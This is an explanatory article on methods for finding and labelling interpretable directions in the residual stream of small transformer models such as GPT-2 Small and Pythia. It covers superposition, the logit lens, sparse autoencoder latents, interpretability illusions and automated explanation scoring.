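# Finding interpretable directions in the residual stream of small transformer language models

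## The residual stream and what a direction in it is

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Many properties of text that a person could name, such as being in French or being a day of the week, seem to correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. Looking for such directions is a large part of interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

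Much of the search for interpretable directions uses small models, because one person with one graphics card can run them over millions of tokens. Three common choices are Pythia-70M, Pythia-410M and GPT-2 Small. The research group EleutherAI released the Pythia family for this sort of study, and these two models have roughly 70 million and 410 million parameters. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million. The residual stream holds 512 numbers per token in Pythia-70M, 768 in GPT-2 Small and 1,024 in Pythia-410M.

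### A running sum

The arithmetic is simple, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set it out in full. A token starts as its embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table. Each layer then has two blocks. The attention block takes the vectors at the current and earlier positions, works out how much weight to give each, and adds a weighted mix of transformed copies to the current vector. The feed-forward block, or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers through a non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result. For layer l:

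x(l) = x(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

In GPT-2, the MLP block takes the vector after attention has added its output, while in the Pythia models both blocks take the same input. After the last layer, the vector is the sum of the embedding and every block's output. The model multiplies this sum by the unembedding matrix to get a number for each token in its vocabulary, then turns those numbers into probabilities.

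Because the unembedding is linear, one can compute how much each block contributed to the score, or logit, for any next token. This split is exact only if one holds the scale of the vector fixed, since the model rescales the vector before each block and again before the unembedding, an operation called LayerNorm. Layers can only add to the stream, so a layer can remove what earlier layers left there only by adding the negative of it.

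### Directions, and reading as against writing

An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. In GPT-2 Small, it is a vector of 768 numbers. A direction is a unit vector in the same 768-dimensional space, and its score on a token is its dot product with the activation, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If we score a direction on a million tokens and the high-scoring ones have something recognisable in common, the direction is a candidate for a feature, meaning a property of the text that the model represents.

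A read direction is a vector used to detect a feature through its score, and a write direction is the vector that the model adds to the stream when the feature is present. The two need not be the same. Suppose a model writes feature A along (1, 0) and feature B along (0.6, 0.8). Scoring with A's write direction gives 1 when only A is present, but also 0.6 when only B is. Scoring with (0.8, −0.6) gives 0.8 for A and 0 for B, so this direction detects A better, even though it points about 37 degrees away from A's write direction.

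Each neuron in an MLP block has one vector that detects a pattern in the stream and another that it adds back, scaled by its activation. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proved that a two-way concept such as male/female also has two vectors at the model's output, one that measures the concept and another that changes it when added. The vector that changes a concept has a positive dot product with that concept's measuring vector and a dot product of zero with the measuring vector of any concept that can vary independently of it.

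*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains the distinction through a change of coordinates. If an invertible matrix A changes the coordinates of the activation space, a write vector v becomes Av, while a read vector w must become A⁻ᵀw to keep its scores unchanged. Converting one kind of vector into the other requires choosing how to measure lengths and angles. In practice, people often use the same array for both. The paper's example is a well-known "refusal direction", which its discoverers added to activations at full length in one experiment and scaled to length one and projected out in another. Both interventions worked, but they test slightly different claims.

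### The linear representation hypothesis

Searching for directions makes sense only if features correspond to directions. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. Park and colleagues found that people use the term in at least three senses. In the subspace sense, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman". In the measurement sense, a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activation's entries) can predict the concept. In the intervention sense, adding a vector changes the concept without changing others. They proved that the three senses can be unified using a suitable definition of angle, which they estimated from how the unembedding vectors vary across the vocabulary. They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2.

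The need for a special definition of angle is a problem for most papers, which report ordinary cosine similarities. Park and colleagues point out that transforming the output-word vectors by any invertible matrix, and undoing the change in the context vectors, leaves the predictions exactly the same. Since training depends only on the predictions, nothing in it singles out the ordinary dot product or cosine similarity as the meaningful measure.

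Their theory also covers only the last layer. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) stress this limit in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, noting that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. One piece of the evidence was that unrelated concepts came out as orthogonal, but the survey also reports a later objection that random vectors in spaces of this size are nearly orthogonal too.

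Lee and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). Counterexamples have already refuted the strong version. The weak version is close to unfalsifiable, because anyone can say that a counterexample wasn't one of the "some". They propose making claims about one feature at a time, in a stated model, layer and dataset. Neel Nanda and others showed how much the choice of feature matters by training linear probes on a small model that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to distinguish black stones from white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes trained to distinguish "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99% on the same boards.

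A successful probe shows that a feature can be decoded, but not that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues treat these as separate claims, and only an intervention provides evidence about the second.

Park and colleagues' formal treatment applies only to concepts with a natural opposite, which "is about an animal" lacks. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a follow-up by Park et al., extends the treatment to concepts without natural opposites. It represents whole categories as polytopes (solids whose corners are the members) and checks the extended treatment on more than 900 related concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

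### Features that need more than one dimension

Days of the week are the best-studied case where a single direction seems insufficient to represent a feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) defined a feature as genuinely multi-dimensional if no rotation can split it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as dog breeds might. They then grouped similar directions learned by a sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds activations from a few members of a large set of directions) and examined the points that each group rebuilt.

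In layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lie in order around a circle. Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups by a combined measure of irreducibility, and the three circles came 9th, 28th and 15th respectively. Nobody could interpret some of the higher-ranked groups, and the researchers say they don't know why they found so few interpretable ones.

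A search for single directions might find one that points at Monday on such a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, Monday scores 1 along that direction, Tuesday and Sunday 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90. Tuesday and Sunday have the same score, so a second direction is needed to tell them apart.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by giving Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from another prompt. GPT-2 got only 8 of the 49 weekday problems right, about what guessing gives, so this task provides no evidence that the smaller model uses its circle.

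Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, re-examined the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lands slightly towards Sunday, and took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift in Llama, but for explicit clock times it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" moved the activation about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activation halfway towards the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

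So the gaps between days look empty, and the plane seems to hold seven separate states. This partly restores the case for single directions, since a direction pointing at Monday, with a threshold somewhere between 0.62 and 1, would pick out Monday. When prompts were ambiguous between two days, the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke, so the score on that day's direction would fall as the prompt indicated the day less clearly. The threshold would work less well on ordinary web text, because the preceding words shift all seven days together by a sizeable fraction of the circle's radius. Weekdays are also a discrete concept, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether a continuous one, like colour, would behave the same way.

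### Why single coordinates are a poor place to look

Even where one direction is enough, it still has to be found. The simplest candidates are the individual coordinates, such as entry 300 of the 768, but *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues that there is little reason to expect features of the residual stream to line up with them. Looking at single coordinates makes more sense inside the MLP blocks, where the non-linear function acts on each number separately. This gives individual neurons a special status that researchers call a privileged basis. Even so, the same paper notes that neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties.

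Every block reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices. If we rotate the whole stream and adjust those matrices to match, the model computes the same function with completely different numbers in each coordinate, except for a small effect from LayerNorm, which depends slightly on the coordinates. If the axes are arbitrary, a feature's direction should be spread over all of them, with a typical entry of about one over the square root of the dimension, or 0.044 in Pythia-70M and 0.036 in GPT-2 Small.

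Trained models don't quite behave like this. Tim Dettmers had found that in large transformers a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the same thing in a 200-million-parameter model at the AI company Anthropic. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded an absolute value of 6 at some point. They also measured kurtosis, a measure of how heavy-tailed a distribution is. The entries of a vector with no favoured axes should look Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of zero. The excess kurtosis of the model's activations was far above zero, and randomly rotating the activations reduced it to almost exactly zero.

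Elhage and colleagues then went through the possible causes:

- **LayerNorm** is the one step in the model that depends on the coordinates. They replaced it with a version that doesn't, and the outliers stayed.
- **Number precision** might favour keeping large and small values in separate coordinates. But rotating a finished model barely changed its loss, and models that they trained with random rotations built in did as well as ordinary ones.
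- **The Adam optimiser**, the standard training algorithm, scales its updates separately for each parameter, so its behaviour depends on the choice of axes. This was the strongest suspect left, though they did not claim to have proved it.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with plain gradient descent plus momentum, which has no preferred axes. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with gradient descent, although gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They call this conclusive. It is hard to see another explanation for that model, but they tested only one very small model on one very simple dataset, so Adam still seems to be the most likely cause of high kurtosis in transformers in general, not a proven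 one.

If Adam is the cause, the outliers are a by-product of training, and a coordinate's large size is no particular reason to think it represents something a person could name. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence, without giving details, that learned features line up with the outlier coordinates, so the question is still open. Either way, the outliers are a nuisance, because any search that favors large or heavy-tailed scores is liable to find them first.

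### Superposition

There is a second reason why an axis, or any direction picked without care, tends to respond to a jumble of things. A model may represent more features than it has dimensions. GPT-2 Small has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 768 dimensions to tell them apart in, before it represents anything about what the text means. The idea that networks pack many features into few dimensions, using directions that are not orthogonal, is called superposition. Nelson Elhage and others at Anthropic made it popular with *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), and Engels and colleagues restate it as a formula:

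x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Here each v is a write direction and each f is the strength of one feature on the current token. The sum has many more terms than the residual stream has dimensions, nearly all the f's are zero on any one token, and any two of the v's have a small dot product.

The smallest interesting case fits on paper. Put three features in a plane, with unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other. Any two of them have a dot product of −0.5. Now read each feature with its own vector, and set negative readings to zero:

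| Features present | Readings | After the threshold at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Feature 1, and feature 2 at strength 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the threshold removes all the interference, so the plane represents the feature as accurately as three dimensions would. When two equally strong features are present, the readings identify the right pair but give each feature half its true strength. Doubling every reading would correct this, but a single feature would then read at twice its true strength. If the second feature is weak enough, its reading is zero. Three equally strong features cancel out, so all three readings are zero.

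How well this scheme works depends on how rare the features are. If each appears independently on 1% of tokens, exactly one is present on about 2.9% of tokens and exactly two on about 0.03%, so the readings are wrong roughly once for every hundred times they are right. The scheme would be useless if each feature appeared on half of all tokens.

Real models have many more dimensions than a plane. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical dot product of 0.036, so twenty other active features would disturb a reading by about 0.16, compared with a signal of 1. The number of directions that fit with only small overlaps grows exponentially with the dimension. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes this more exact by separating linear representation, where the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors, from linear accessibility, where a linear read-out can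 recover each feature. If both are required, fewer features can be stored than with non-linear decoding, but the number is still exponential in the number of neurons.

Most directions in the residual stream are polysemantic. A direction chosen at random overlaps slightly with thousands of features, so it responds to whichever of them are strongly active.

### The search problem

Given a model, a layer and a body of text, the problem is to choose a function I that scores how interpretable a direction u is, then find the unit vector u that maximizes I(u). In GPT-2 Small, the candidates form a sphere with 767 degrees of freedom, far too many to check one by one, and under superposition I(u) probably has a great many local peaks.

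The answer depends on every choice fixed in that statement. For example, "interpretable" could mean that a short written label predicts where the direction scores high, or that removing the direction changes the model's output in a way that makes sense. A direction can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

The choice of text matters just as much, because a direction for legal citations will look like noise on children's stories. Lee and colleagues recall an older example of this problem. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, was reported to solve 75% of "a is to b as c is to what" puzzles by vector arithmetic, but it solved less than 30% of a broader set. The experiments that Lee and colleagues collect on sentiment, political perspective and truthfulness mostly find the clearest directions in layers around the middle of the network.

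Repeating the search for the single best direction may return the same one each time, so finding a set of directions requires a rule that keeps them apart. The traditional rule is that they be orthogonal, which limits the set to 768 directions in GPT-2 Small and can cause problems in much smaller sets. In the three-feature plane, if the search correctly finds feature 1, the only orthogonal direction left scores 0.87 on feature 2 and −0.87 on feature 3. That direction is a polysemantic mixture of the two, and no later step can find either of them cleanly. A set with more directions than dimensions cannot be orthogonal, and the usual substitute is sparsity, meaning that only a few directions should be active on any one token.

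## Finding out what a direction responds to

A direction starts out as an unlabelled list of numbers, whichever method a researcher used to find it. The text on which it scores high and the next tokens it makes more likely both help researchers label it.

### From a vector to a label

Suppose the direction belongs to layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. The researcher runs a large body of text (a corpus) through the model and computes the direction's score on every token. The researcher then sorts the tokens by score and reads the highest-scoring ones along with the words before them. Neuronpedia is a website with a page of results (a dashboard) for each direction in many published sets. Its GPT-2 Small dashboards use 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens in total.

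Reading only the top-scoring examples is risky, because a direction may respond to something else at lower scores. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case in GPT-2 Small, involving a latent (one hidden unit of a sparse autoencoder, with its own read and write directions). This latent is active on about 30% of tokens, but reaches its largest values, usually around 14.7, only on the first token of a text. Someone who read only the top examples would label it "first token" and find no exceptions. Yet most of its activations are much smaller and fall on later tokens, and a random sample of them usually looks unrelated.

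So the sample has to include middling and low scores too. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) divided each latent's range into four bands of equal width and drew five passages from each. They added ten passages on which the latent was inactive and ten near misses, which scored below its threshold. Then they had a language model write labels from the 16 highest-scoring passages in a different corpus. Using only the labels, the same language model recognised 71% of the passages that activated a latent, but only 37% of those in the lowest band. The drop may come partly from flaws in the labels and partly from noise in the weak activations.

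The tokens with the most negative scores are as worth reading as those with the most positive, because reversing a direction flips the sign of every score. The negative tokens may share a different property, or they may have nothing in common except lacking the property the positive ones share. Sparse autoencoders set negative values to zero, so their latents have no negative scores to read. Among the ten most frequently active latents, Gao and colleagues often found two pointing in nearly opposite directions, but the less active of the two always seemed uninterpretable. They suspect a training failure in which one latent cancels stray activations of the other.

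Some researchers write labels by hand, as in a human audit of directions from independent component analysis (ICA), while others have a language model write them and score them automatically. Either way, the label is a guess based on text the researcher has already seen, so it needs a test on new prompts. For a direction labelled "legal citations", some prompts should contain citations in various styles from various courts. Others should be near misses, such as a news story about a trial, an academic reference full of page numbers, or a football fixture written "Arsenal v. Chelsea". If the fixture scores as high as the citations, the direction may just be detecting a "v." between two names.

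*Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) reports a small comparison of inputs for latent 18206 in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, which often fires on women's names. GPT-2 splits "Carole" into "Car" and "ole", and the latent fires especially strongly on "ole". It doesn't fire on "ole" alone but does fire on "Carol", so it seems to respond to the name rather than the fragment.

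### Reading a direction through the unembedding

Top examples show what a direction detects. Multiplying the direction by the unembedding matrix shows how it affects the model's prediction. If d is the direction and W is the matrix, Wd is a list of about 50,000 numbers in GPT-2, one per token. Ignoring the LayerNorm rescaling, each number is how much adding d to the final activation would raise that token's logit.

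The idea goes back to *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by nostalgebraist, who applied the unembedding to whole activations from GPT-2's intermediate layers and called this the logit lens. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, and then good guesses at the next token, often long before the last layer.

This isn't guaranteed to work, because a model could use different coordinates in every layer. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep everything in the same coordinates. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. The lens works less well on some other models, and nostalgebraist later added a variant that helps a great deal with some of these.

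Late layers are easier to read because fewer blocks remain before the output. A direction added after the last block can affect the prediction only through the unembedding. A direction in layer 2 can also affect it through every later block that reads it, and Wd omits those effects. Using the J-lens, a related method that lists the top tokens for an activation, De Schamphelaere and colleagues saw a similar difference in a much larger model. They gave the model 92 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as one about the capital of the largest island nation, where the step is "Indonesia". Lists from layers 42 to 56 included the unstated step 59% of the time, compared with 25% for layers 28 to 42. Some of this gap may arise because the earlier layers don't yet contain the step.

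For a latent, the natural choice for d is the write direction, since that is the vector added to the stream. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried the read and write directions, each with the embedding matrix and then with the unembedding matrix. They had a language model write a description from each list of tokens, and checked how well the descriptions predicted which inputs activate the latent. They chose the write direction with the unembedding matrix.

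Dashboards usually show only the ten or so tokens with the largest values, which can hide the pattern. Bloom and Lin looked at the whole list for latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. In most lists, the values form a rough bell curve with a few outliers at the top. These outliers are often related words, while the tokens at the bottom rarely make sense. Judging by its top ten, latent 89 seemed to promote tokens made of two capital letters, but the full list showed that it promotes all-capitals tokens in general. The top ten for latent 4467 had no obvious theme, but the full list showed that it promotes tokens that don't begin with a space.

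To find such patterns, Bloom and Lin borrowed a test from genetics that checks whether a given set of tokens, such as past-tense verbs, ranks unusually high in the list. The test can find only the sets that somebody thought to try. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) avoids this limit by training a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix, so that the groupings come from the matrix. A handful of learned features can then account for a token's score.

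The tokens a latent promotes may not match the tokens that activate it. The set test identified latent 2896 as promoting boys' names, and the tokens it suppresses most are strongly female. But the latent often fires on punctuation after "he" or "his".

### When top examples mislead

The best-known warning about top examples dates from 2021 and concerns BERT, an older Google model that learned by filling in missing words. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model and kept one final-layer vector of 768 numbers for each sentence. They then picked single coordinates, which they call neurons, and read the ten highest-scoring sentences from each dataset. Neuron 221 looked perfectly interpretable until they changed the dataset:

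| Dataset | Sentences | What the top sentences for neuron 221 have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | 58,645 | They open with a date and report an event |
| Online novels | 198,085 | Somebody takes an object out of a bag or pocket |

The fourth dataset was a random sample of 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia.

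To find out how common this was, two people examined each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top tens for neurons, compared with 14% of the random draws, so they weren't just imagining the patterns. But neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions, and for 82% of them, both annotators found a pattern in the ten highest-scoring inputs. A search that accepts any direction with a clear theme in its top ten would therefore accept most directions.

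"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" explains the illusion mainly by geometry. The four datasets occupy different regions of BERT's space, and within each region similar sentences lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours with a shared topic, even if that topic doesn't become more common along the direction. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest, and even the furthest 10%, so outliers alone don't explain it. Outliers did appear often in the top tens. In the Quora data, the furthest 1% of sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the top ten for 56 neurons. The readers also differed in how many patterns they found, with one averaging 0.56 per direction and another 1.6.

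Some directions did keep a meaning across datasets, but finding them required looking at sentences across the whole range of scores. Bolukbasi and colleagues split the sentences into five equal groups by score and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. Within a single dataset, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23–30% of neuron–token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The pattern held in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, a small share but far more than chance would produce in all four. They advise testing every interpretation on more than one dataset.

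It is unclear how strongly the result applies to GPT-2 Small. The BERT study used one vector per sentence from the last layer, while work on the residual stream scores individual tokens, usually in earlier layers. A latent that is inactive on most tokens should also be harder to misinterpret than a random direction that gives every sentence some score. But the cause that Bolukbasi and colleagues identify, similar texts lying close together, is unlikely to be specific to BERT.

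### Two labels for one latent

Most people who look up a direction in GPT-2 Small will encounter the sparse autoencoders that Joseph Bloom (2024) released in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. They have 24,576 latents for each of the twelve layers, and Neuronpedia has an automatic label for every latent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) calls them the de facto reference release for the model. Bloom warned that dashboards rely on top examples, "which can be very misleading".

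GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled latent 13873 in layer 7 "phrases related to movement or action towards a specific direction", while GPT-4o mini labeled it "references to locations or directions". A sentence about where a village is would fit only the second label.

The tokens the latent promotes suggest a third reading. The top five are "fray", "midst", "bloodstream", "confines" and "realm", followed by "depths", "realms", "equation", "abyss" and "woods". All fit naturally after "into the", "in the" or "within the". Perhaps the latent fires where the next word is likely to name something one can be inside, literally or figuratively. Five more blocks come after this point in the model, so the list is suggestive at best.

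New prompts could decide between the three readings. Each type below would need a dozen or so variants, and the entries show what each reading predicts:

| Prompt | Movement in a direction | Locations or directions | Something to be inside comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She walked north" | High | High | Low |
| "The village is in Spain" | Low | High | Low |
| "That is still within the" | Low | Low | High |

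It would also help to read examples from the whole range of scores. The latent is active on 0.141% of tokens, or roughly 4,400 tokens in the dashboard's corpus, so the top twenty are less than half a percent of them. A second corpus would also be worth trying, because the dashboard uses OpenWebText, the collection of web pages that Bloom used to train the autoencoder.

The two explainers often agree. On Neuronpedia, their explanations for latent 3477 in layer 2 are "words related to weight" and "mentions of weight", and both explanations for latent 618 in layer 0 are "mentions of logos". This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both explainers may have seen the same top examples, and a misleading set would mislead both.

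### Writing the examples instead of finding them

Searching a corpus can find only what the corpus contains. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a language model to write the activating text instead, and call the result a Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel, or MAEM. It starts as a copy of the model under study, in this case Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. They add the direction v to the copy's residual stream at a placeholder token near the start of the network, and the copy writes a text x. The original model then processes x, and the copy's reward is

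s(v, x) = max over tokens t of cos(v, hₜ(x))

where hₜ(x) is the original model's layer-42 activation at token t. Because the formula takes the maximum, one token whose activation points the right way is enough. During training, the maximum covers only the last 16 tokens, and a small penalty discourages long texts. Before this stage, the copy learned from 8 million pairs of a direction and a text that activates it. None of this requires anyone to label a direction, and anyone can check a text by running it through the original model.

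De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared MAEM with corpus search by looking for text that would reproduce each of 486 activations from documents outside the training data. They subtracted the average activation from both the target activation and the text's activation before computing cosines, since all activations share a large common component. The best passage for each target in 10 million tokens reached an average cosine of 0.57. A single MAEM text averaged 0.76, and the best of eight averaged 0.82. The corpus search average rose by about 0.025 each time the corpus doubled. At that rate, corpus search would need well over a billion tokens to match a single MAEM text, though the researchers decline to extrapolate that far.

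The MAEM was trained only on English web text, so it was also tested on 21 other sources, including foreign languages, program code and mathematics. For each source, it was compared with a search of that source's own text. The MAEM did better than the search on 12 sources, worse on 7 (Hindi, Thai, Go, Haskell, SQL, Lean and Isabelle) and about the same on 2. Copied text may explain some of the worse results. For Lean and Isabelle, two languages for formal proofs, the target passage appeared word for word in the search corpus about a third of the time.

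They then gave the MAEM the read directions of 512 latents from a sparse autoencoder that it had not seen in training. The best of eight texts activated the latent 89% of the time, and 31% of the time it did so more strongly than any example in the 10-million-token corpus. About 6.5% of the latents never fired in 64 attempts. The success rate was 62% for the rarest quarter of latents and 97–98% for the rest. The MAEM also failed far more often on latents for lists and tables than on latents for topics, possibly because a direction alone doesn't specify the layout that the text needs.

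MAEM texts were stronger examples than corpus passages but led to worse labels. Labels that a language model wrote from MAEM texts predicted whether new passages would activate the direction with 68% accuracy, compared with 81% for labels written from corpus passages. The MAEM labels were too narrow. They excluded 99% of the non-activating passages but matched only 38% of the activating ones. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which favours the single best text and gives no credit for variety. The test passages also came from a corpus, which gives an advantage to labels written from corpus text.

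The MAEM did much better when the task was to recognise a known concept. The team built a direction for each of 334 concepts by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. A language model then had to pick the right concept out of ten. It did so 96% of the time when shown eight MAEM texts, compared with 61% when shown eight corpus passages.

All these results come from one layer of a single model more than 200 times the size of GPT-2 Small. A MAEM starts as a copy of the model under study, so one for GPT-2 Small would at first write much worse text, unless somebody adapted a larger model instead. Running 10 million tokens through GPT-2 Small also takes little compute, so corpus search will probably remain the sensible first step for models of that size.

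## Explanation scores and searches that maximise them

Writing test prompts by hand is practical for one direction, but Bloom's autoencoders for GPT-2 Small have nearly 300,000 latents. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the test in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had one language model write a label for a neuron and a second predict from the label how active the neuron would be on each token. The label's explanation score measures how well these predictions match the true values. The same team also tried searching for the direction that maximises this score.

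### The simulation score

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give a step-by-step account of the method. The team at OpenAI ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. GPT-4 read these passages with the neuron's value on each token and wrote a short label. GPT-4 then acted as a simulator: given only the label and some text, it predicted the neuron's value on every token. The simulation score is the correlation between the true values a and the simulated values s:

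r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(sₜ − s̄)²)

Here ā and s̄ are averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the two sets of values rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Doubling every prediction leaves the score unchanged, so the simulator only has to get the relative sizes right.

Suppose the true values on five tokens are 0, 0, 2, 5 and 8. Four sets of predictions would score as follows:

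| What the predictions get right | Predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everything | 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 | 0.97 |
| Only the largest value | 0, 0, 0, 0, 8 | 0.81 |
| Which tokens are active, but not how strongly | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.79 |
| Everything except the largest value | 0, 0, 2, 5, 0 | 0.26 |

The predictions in the last row are exactly right on four of the five tokens but get by far the lowest score, while those in the second row miss two of the three active tokens and score 0.81. This happens because correlation depends on squared distances from the average, and the largest value alone supplies 25 of the 48 units of squared distance in the true values. A label can therefore score well by describing little more than the peaks, which is the same problem that comes from reading only the top examples.

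Whether this matters depends on how much the smaller activations affect the model's output. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that in an image network, a neuron's effect on the output was spread quite evenly across all inputs. A sparse latent is zero on most tokens, so this result can't carry over directly, but it is a reason not to dismiss intermediate activations as noise.

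Bills and colleagues also proposed a better measure, ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's values with the simulated ones inside the running model and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They then divided this by the change caused by replacing the neuron's values with their average, and subtracted the result from 1. Predictions score 1 if they leave the model's output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the average. Ablation scoring took too much compute to run on every neuron, so they mostly used correlation, after finding that it tracked the ablation score reasonably well.

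### Which text to score on

Most neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample of text may contain almost no activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, calculated on a mix of the passages with the highest activations and passages drawn at random. This became the usual practice, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* followed when comparing latents with other kinds of direction in Pythia-70M. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe it as a way to reduce variance that takes little compute but introduces bias.

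The bias is easy to see in the residual stream. *Explainer—AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, a forum post about an early experiment of this kind, reports that some directions had high activations throughout a fragment of text. GPT-4's labels could distinguish high-scoring fragments from random ones but couldn't explain the variation within a fragment.

Such a label can still score very well. Suppose half the tokens come from top passages, where the true values alternate between 4 and 6, and half come from random passages, where the true values are all zero. A simulator that predicts 1 throughout the top passages and 0 elsewhere gets a correlation of 0.96, although it predicts none of the alternation. So a high top-and-random score on the residual stream may mean only that the label names the topic of the top passages.

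### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should be a yes-or-no test of whether a passage activates the latent. Because latents are so sparse, most of the variation in their values is between zero and nonzero. If we add 95 tokens to the five-token example, all with the latent inactive and every prediction zero, the score for predictions that identify the active tokens but not their strengths rises from 0.79 to 0.90. The score for predictions that find only the peak rises only from 0.81 to 0.83.

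They introduced two simple scores that work this way. In detection, a language model gets the label and a passage and predicts whether the passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, the model gets the label and a passage with some tokens marked, and predicts whether the latent is active on the marked tokens.

Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. Suppose a latent is active on "the" only in legal documents, and its label is "the word 'the'". The label would do well in fuzzing, because it identifies the right token, but badly in detection, because nearly every English passage contains "the". Conversely, a label can do well in detection by describing the right kind of passage without saying which token matters.

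Both are much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimated these costs in 2024, using 100 passages per latent:

| Score | Input tokens per latent | Cost per 100,000 latents, Llama 70B | Cost per 100,000 latents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
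| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The form of simulation that uses less compute requires the probabilities the simulator assigns to tokens in its own prompt, but the providers of the best closed models didn't offer those probabilities.

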